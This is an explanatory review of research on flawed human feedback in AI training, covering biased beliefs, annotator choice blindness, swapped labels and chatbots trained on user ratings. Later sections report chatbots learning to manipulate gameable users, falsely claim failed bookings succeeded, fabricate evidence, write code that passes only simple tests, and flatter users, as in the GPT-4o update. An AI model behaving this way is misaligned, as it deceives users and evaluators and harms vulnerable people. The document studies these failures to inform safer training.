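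Shah and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases. One bias was overconfidence, which made the simulated people underestimate the chance of slipping and take short routes past danger. Learning the bias from data gave better estimates of what the person wanted than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, developers will need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

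Varied tasks can still rule out particular explanations. Suppose someone puts thick mats below the cliff, so that a fall costs 5 points instead of 100. If the woman thinks there is a 10% chance of a fall, the edge route is now worth 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3.5 points to her, and she will switch to it. If instead she dislikes edges by 6 points, she will still take the safe route. A developer who had narrowed the explanations to these two could tell them apart with one more choice. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because a woman who dislikes edges only when there are no mats would also switch. Most people would find that explanation far-fetched, but the machine needs that judgement as one of its assumptions.

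The developer could also ask her how likely the robot is to slip. An answer of 10% supports the first explanation, and 0% supports the second. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, because these can change with details as trivial as question order. But the chance of slipping on a tile is a much narrower question, and the developer can score her answer if someone tests the tiles. Her answer may contain the same reporting errors as any stated probability, but it provides information that her choices don't.

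### Estimating what people think their actions will do

If a developer knows a person's goal, the person's mistakes are evidence of what they believe. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that uses this idea to estimate a person's beliefs about dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action.

The method assumes that people usually choose the actions that seem best to them, with some randomness. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where

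*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R* + *γV*(*s*′)]

*R* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing from the next situation, and *γ* is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The person computes this expectation using their own beliefs about which situation will come next. Ordinary methods assume those beliefs are correct and solve for the reward. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks where they know the reward and solve for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely. They can then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

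The method needs several tasks. If someone only ever tries to reach one corner of a grid, their behaviour fits the belief that every button leads straight to that corner. That belief wouldn't explain what they do when the target moves. In tests on simulated users with scrambled controls, who might press "left" expecting to go down, the method's estimates improved with more tasks. A variant of an earlier method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

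Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. Using the method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. They then built an assistant that estimated where the player expected each button press to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

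This shows that the estimate was useful, but not that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who knew the speed but couldn't react in time might have played in a similar way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The difference would matter for an assistant that tried to correct the player's beliefs, though it hardly matters for one that steers a spacecraft.

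Developers often don't know what people want or what they believe. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) estimate both at once from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know about this problem may give it a low rating for doing the right thing. A system that assumed she knew might conclude that she wants the living room cleaned even if the robot gets stuck there.

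Their method assumes that the owner imagines what a good robot would do, given her wants and her beliefs about the robot, and compares the real robot with it:

expected rating = top rating × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the imagined robot would have taken the real robot's first action, *p*₂ the same for the second action, and so on up to *p*ₙ. If the probabilities for three actions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 2.2 out of 5. The method starts with a range of possible wants and beliefs, and adjusts both until they make the actual ratings likely.

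Gong and Zhang tested their method in a simulation and in a study where the robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. They report that the method recovered people's preferences better than three alternatives, two of which assumed that people understood the robot correctly. A system that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of what someone wants. In part of the simulation, for example, the simulated person thought that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. Someone with that belief who wants the robot at the bottom of the grid will approve of "up" commands, so a system that assumes she understands the commands will infer that she wants it at the top.

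Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to joint estimation, because the method assumes that people pursue what they want sensibly, given their beliefs, and that they rate robots according to the formula. If owners mostly rate a vacuum cleaner by how clean the floor looks, the method could get both their beliefs and their wants wrong.

Some false beliefs do little damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulations in which the person underestimated how often a move would go in an unintended direction. The errors in the inferred rewards closely tracked how much this false belief changed the person's behaviour, and small changes in behaviour led to small errors. In the cliff example, a woman on firm ground who thinks the risk is 1% still takes the edge route, as she would if she knew the risk was zero. If she thinks the risk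 is 4%, she changes her route, and her choice becomes misleading.

### Beliefs about the AI's own abilities

People who give feedback also have beliefs about how skilled the AI is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied these beliefs in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who expects perfect driving may prefer it. If training then produces a clumsy driver that imitates her choice, the car may go over the edge.

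Their belief-based preference model gives the probability that a labeller prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

P(1 preferred) = exp(*αA*₁) / [exp(*αA*₁) + exp(*αA*₂)]

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sums of the advantages of the actions in each clip, with later ones discounted. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the driver would do on average in the same situation. *α* sets how consistently the labeller picks the clip with the higher total. An earlier model computed these advantages for a perfect driver, while Dandekar and colleagues compute them for the driver the labeller imagines. With *α* = 1, a labeller who thinks the cliff road is 2 points better will prefer it 88% of the time. If she imagines a clumsier driver and thinks the road is 2 points worse, she will prefer it 12% of the time.

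The ideal belief is the one that leads to the best policy that training can actually produce from the comparisons, which may be far from perfect driving. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on what a wrong belief can cost. If the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by *δ*, the trained policy loses at most

*δ* / (1 − *γ*)

With *δ* = 2 and *γ* = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 points. It reaches 20 only if the AI faces the same bad decision at every step, losing 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on. With *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 200, so it is of little use for tasks where the distant future matters. The proof also assumes that labellers compare single actions without noise and that the trained policy follows every preference exactly.

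When several estimates are wrong, Dandekar and colleagues use the largest *δ* in the same formula. The resulting limit on the loss seems too low. If a labeller overrates one action by 2 points and underrates the alternative by 2, she can prefer an action that is almost 4 points worse, so the loss could be nearly twice that limit.

In a simulation, an agent on a grid had to avoid cliffs but sometimes moved at random. Simulated labellers gave preferences based on how often they thought this happened. Preferences based on the correct rate gave the best results at three of the four rates tested. When the agent never moved at random, it averaged 7.92 points if the labellers knew this and 3.47 if they thought it did so half the time. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which scored 3.11 points when labellers assumed no randomness and 1.47 when they assumed the correct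 rate.

To see whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, the researchers showed one group of participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers collected data from 259 people, but only 146 passed their checks, and they randomly dropped 8 of those to get three groups of 46.

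People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so its results may not apply to less certain labellers.

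This study has a similar problem to the cliff experiment. A video of a crash could make people think the car drives badly, but it could also make them care more about safety in general. The researchers asked participants to comment on the car's driving, and GPT-4 rated the comments from people who had seen the crash as less favourable. But unlike Shaheen and colleagues, who used slip ratings, they didn't test whether those opinions explained the preferences.

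Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an AI's known limitations, or regularly showing them what its latest version does. Both should help if labellers expect too much of it. But ideally, labellers' beliefs would match what the AI will be able to do after training, which nobody knows when labelling starts. Labellers who watch an early version crash may steer it away from roads it would later have handled well.

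## Annotators whose choices were secretly swapped

The labellers in the cliff and driving studies had mistaken beliefs about the task. Labellers may also have only a vague idea of what they prefer. RLHF treats each choice as evidence of a preference the person already had, but psychologists have long argued that people often construct their preferences while they answer, partly from the wording and layout of the question. A person can report such a preference sincerely and still choose differently next week.

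In a March 2026 preprint, a researcher tested how well people keep track of such choices by secretly replacing the AI answers they had picked with the ones they had rejected.

### From faces to AI answers

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those they reported in later interviews, they detected no more than 26%.

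The researchers called this choice blindness. Some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that could only apply to their real choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. The same group later got similar results with jam and tea. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the swaps.

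In the 2026 version, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training assistants. After each choice, both answers disappeared. In ten of the 20 rounds, one answer then came back with a message saying the worker had selected it as the better one, and the worker had to explain why. In four of those ten rounds, it was the answer they had rejected.

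The workers explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure. Language models sorted the written explanations by which answer they referred to, and the researcher checked the results.

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 (9%) | The responses might be mixed up |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | It gave more detail about Columbus's plans |
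| Reasons that fit the swapped-in answer | 42 (21%) | It gave a clear list of steps |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 (35.5%) | It was a good response |

The 42 explanations that fit the swapped-in answer are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they hadn't made. The 69 that fit the original answer suggest that those workers remembered something about their real choice. They may have written from memory without rereading the screen, or noticed the swap and carried on. The vague explanations could have many causes, including a worker wanting to finish quickly.

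### Noticing without objecting

The main criticism of choice blindness experiments is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs on a computer screen and later asked participants to pick out the pairs that had been swapped. In the first experiment, with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. They later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. Many who had kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened, on average, during unreported swaps, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

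The results were weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly picked about 9% of the other pairs. Memory may partly explain the difference, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Johansson had already addressed the criticism that participants notice the swaps but are afraid of saying something odd. In 2005, he told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had confirmed the effect was real.

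Other studies also found that people report many more swaps later than they do immediately. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people noticed 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% immediately and more than half afterwards. Some of the later reports may be guesses, since people who learn there was a trick may not want to admit they missed it.

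None of these studies used AI answers, so they can't show how many of the 50 workers noticed more than they wrote. But the design gave the workers little reason to object. They were doing paid work, were told on screen that they had chosen the answer, and could no longer see the alternative. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, because the researcher excluded only those whose text differed by about a tenth or less. Workers who criticised the swapped-in answer without mentioning a mix-up were counted as missing the swap.

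The sample is also small. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that went undetected, but this treats all 200 swaps as independent. Each worker saw four swaps, and someone who misses one may be likely to miss the rest. If every worker had either caught all four or missed all four, the interval would be about 80% to 96%. Most swaps would still have gone unreported, but the result comes from one preprint with one group of online workers.

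### Did the original choices mean anything?

Someone can choose for good reasons and then miss a swap because they have forgotten the details. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) provide evidence of this in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They repeated the face experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who immediately reported 16.9% of the swaps. The participants then rated every face separately, without being reminded which ones they had chosen, and 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later.

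People rated the faces they had originally chosen higher than the ones they had rejected, even after a swap. If the original choices had been random, the ratings should have been about equal. The table shows the rating differences in standard deviations.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
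| They explained the swapped-in face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap affected people's preferences, since the gap on the same day was only about half as large as when nothing had happened. Explaining a real choice widened the gap. Both effects had disappeared by the second rating. This fits the view that people have fairly stable preferences that the situation can temporarily shift. If the same is true of people's preferences between AI answers, a label still reflects what the person likes, but may also reflect what they were doing a few minutes earlier.

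The workers made their choices before the experimenter swapped anything, and in ordinary annotation the software would have saved those choices correctly, so the 91% figure isn't an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. The experiment is more relevant to cases where a software fault or an AI system changes labels after annotators have chosen them. Asking these workers to confirm their past choices would have caught few of those changes.

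The workers' written reasons would have been more useful. A checker who compared each explanation with both answers could have spotted the 69 cases in which the worker described the answer they had originally chosen. Together with the 18 objections, those cases would have exposed 43.5% of the swaps, although the checker might also have raised some false alarms.

### Training a reward model on swapped labels

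The same researcher also tested how swapped labels affect a reward model. The researcher randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 answer pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the resulting data using DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers represents the model's confidence that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. The researcher measured the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. According to a curve fitted to the results, this gap halved when about 16% of DeBERTa's training labels were swapped and about 33% of Gemma's. Gemma may have tolerated more swapped labels because it is larger, but the two models also have different designs, so the comparison can't show whether size was the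 cause.

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher. As the share of swapped labels rose, accuracy at first fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

A simple calculation shows how the gap can shrink so much while accuracy barely moves. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a share *s* of the labels is swapped at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

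*p* = 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s*

and the score gap that fits those labels best is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With 20% of labels swapped, the gap is less than half its original size, but A still has the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so in this idealised case it wouldn't fall until half the labels were swapped. Real models learn from limited data, so they start getting some pairs wrong earlier.

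A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would make the same choices if every gap shrank by half. The harm comes when answers end up in the wrong order, or when the training method weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for changing the model too much. In the second case, halving the score has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

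To test how swapped labels affect actual choices, the researcher used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers and rated the picks with a separate "gold" score. Selection with a reward model trained on unswapped labels raised the gold score by 0.335. With half of the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking at random. This is expected because labels that are right only half the time contain no information about which answer is better, so the result is little evidence of what happens at lower error rates.

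The faulty reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. This would happen even if the scores were pure noise, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. A developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. The researcher swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps in one version, and the 30% with the smallest gaps in another. Swapping the close calls, where the gaps were smallest, did more damage. A likely reason is that the model can learn what clear cases show from many other pairs, while close calls contain finer distinctions that are rare in the rest of the data. Human mistakes are probably most common among close calls too, but an unsure person will get some of them right, whereas the researcher reversed them all.

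Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong in this sense. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and the preprint infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noisy. That estimate looks low, because if researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% for each. Neither figure accounts for real differences in taste, which probably explain some of the disagreement. Whatever the true rate, the researcher swapped labels in a dataset that already contained errors.

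### AI judges

Developers also use language models to compare answers, so the preprint includes a similar test of 15 AI judges. After a judge chose one answer, the experimenter calmly replied as if it had chosen the other. The judges accepted this between 0% and 34% of the time, depending on the model. When the experimenter removed a judge's earlier reasoning from the conversation, acceptance rose in some models from almost zero to more than half. The judges seem to have caught the error mainly by comparing the reply with their earlier text. Unlike a person, who may remember a choice after it leaves the screen, they had no record of it outside the conversation.

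*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes experiments in which a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when told that the answer was its own, but not when told that it came from another model.

The AI judges gave in much more readily to social pressure. When the experimenter described a judge's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the judge almost always switched. A judge can know what it chose and still defer to the user, so this isn't choice blindness. Training on people's ratings may encourage such deference. Most automated comparisons involve neither kind of reply, so these results matter mainly when a judge discusses its decisions or reviews them later. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may behave differently.

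### Asking differently

The preprint suggests studying whether people make the same choice when asked again. It also suggests trying other ways of asking, such as collecting calibrated confidence ratings, comparing answers in tournaments, and having annotators deliberate before they choose. It doesn't test any of these.

Some evidence supports asking annotators how strong their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. A developer could instead keep the weak ones as soft labels, such as 0.6 instead of 1 for a slight preference, to preserve some information about close calls.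 But about a quarter of the strong preferences weren't repeated either, and ten people are too few to give precise rates.

The evidence for deliberation is less direct. Johansson and colleagues found that people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but that shows better memory or attention, not necessarily better choices. Telling annotators to be careful may not achieve much. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who were warned noticed swaps sooner but didn't notice more of them.

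## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

In the cliff-walking and choice-blindness experiments, researchers shaped what people believed. A chatbot that learns from ratings of its own answers can do the same, because each answer affects the beliefs of the person rating it. For example, a thumbs-up for shopping advice partly reflects how good the advice made the purchase sound.

Developers still have good reasons to want these ratings. Users give them for free, while paid annotators are expensive. The ratings come in large numbers from the people the product has to please, and they show what each person likes, which helps developers personalise answers. But users usually rate advice before it has had any consequences.

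### Simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot that rarely did anything harmful in most of their tests before this training. Another language model played the users and gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

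In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then held the next batch. KTO suits these ratings because it needs only a rating of each answer, whereas RLHF usually needs someone to compare two answers to the same question.

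| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked, although the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers |
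| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The ratings fail for different reasons in different settings. A traveller who can't see that the booking tool failed gives an honest rating based on the false belief that her flight is booked. A man who wants support for his drug habit may have no false beliefs. He accurately reports with a thumbs-up that he liked the answer, but the developer is wrong to treat this as evidence that the answer was good for him.

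Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug habit probably don't want it to encourage the habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

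A simplified example shows why training on users' ratings favours chatbots that treat gameable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sensible advice. A chatbot that gives everybody sensible advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everybody gets 2%. A chatbot can reach 100% only by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it approves of. A developer who read 100 random conversations with that chatbot would find sensible advice in about 98 of them.

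Each simulated user came with a short background, which gave the chatbot clues by suggesting that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting still emerged when the backgrounds didn't describe gameable users as gullible. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

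### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

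In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline conversations that passed it were enough to teach the chatbot to behave badly.

Standard tests did little to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the chatbot much safer in the therapy setting, so a developer relying on the benchmarks might think the safeguard had worked.

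When the researchers let a chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. This doesn't show whether its intentions were good or bad, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answers.

The study's main weakness is its lack of real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that led the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results can't show how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setting unrealistic, because its simulated users have a good experience after doing something harmful. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give such feedback. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly giving them increasingly harmful advice, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

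### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Around the same time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a milder version of the problem on real people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

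The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model specific to that kind of question and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

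| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the model's outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more accurate. When the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task.

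Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models did it more convincingly. One trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, while the originals sometimes switched partway through from defending one option to defending the other.

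The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write faulty code that passed simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. The reward correlated with evaluators' judgements almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests that the code could pass.

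Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The evaluators' stated confidence is less reliable than their verdicts. When they judged programs, a verdict given with 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, while one given with 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect. Someone who thought her verdict was 60% likely to be right could therefore expect $5.80 if she claimed certainty and only $3.20 if she claimed 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the answers as probabilities. But the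 payments did reward correct verdicts, and the error rates are based on those verdicts.

These experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and evaluators with little time, so the percentages are no guide to current chatbots. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, Gao and colleagues had already shown that optimising a model against an imperfect reward model can make its true performance worse. Wen and colleagues showed that the resulting errors can get past real people as well as the reward model. Later studies found related problems, including one that can arise even when raters judge every answer correctly.

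### Unwanted traits that come with good answers

A reward model learns which answers people choose but not why, so training can also reinforce any unwanted trait that tends to come with better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with a model they had trained to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing the words "can you". About half of its answers to these prompts were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were worse and didn't mention it.

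GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs, the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI and the other didn't, while the reverse was true of only 0.1%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. After RLHF, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

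Hahm and colleagues also tried nine more serious traits, including sexism, promoting Coca-Cola and seeking self-preservation. They generated up to 16 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best. All nine traits became more common as the number of answers increased.

Using better raters doesn't necessarily solve this. The researchers repeated the keyword experiment with four independent reward models, all of which scored answers higher if they didn't mention AI and the content was otherwise similar. Mentions of AI still increased, because the reward models correctly gave the better answers higher scores.

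With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the share of answers mentioning AI peaked at 59% and 67%, but the trained models' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the trained model won more than 90% of the time, but every answer mentioned AI. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining also reduced the unwanted trait, but quality improved more slowly.

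When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the trait and quality, the trait stopped spreading. They had created that link on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether similar links arise in ordinary training. Agreeableness seems a plausible candidate for such a link, since good answers are often friendly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

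The update combined several changes, including fresher data, different uses of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

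Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 in user ratings.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed its verdict on either answer, but training now favours flattery.

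Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do better both in training and in a test that counts the same kind of rating. The expert testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't depend on users' ratings.

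OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

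These accounts are useful because they describe a deployed product, but they don't measure how much each change contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reward signal would have caused the problem on its own.

### High ratings for risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from real use. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used language models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values.

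Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the more common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, such as a suspicion that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. It seldom invented false information.

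Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe. They also found that a reward model sometimes favoured riskier answers even though its developers had trained it to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

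This doesn't prove that people like a conversation because it is risky. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may give a thumbs-up because the chatbot wrote what they asked for. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. A conversation with disempowerment potential may also do no harm.

A few conversations, though, showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them, then returned to say they had regretted it immediately or the words hadn't sounded like them. Others adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if people expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many cases.

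### Asking again after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate and later judgements more directly by asking the same people twice. They had 200 online participants use a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see which products met it. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

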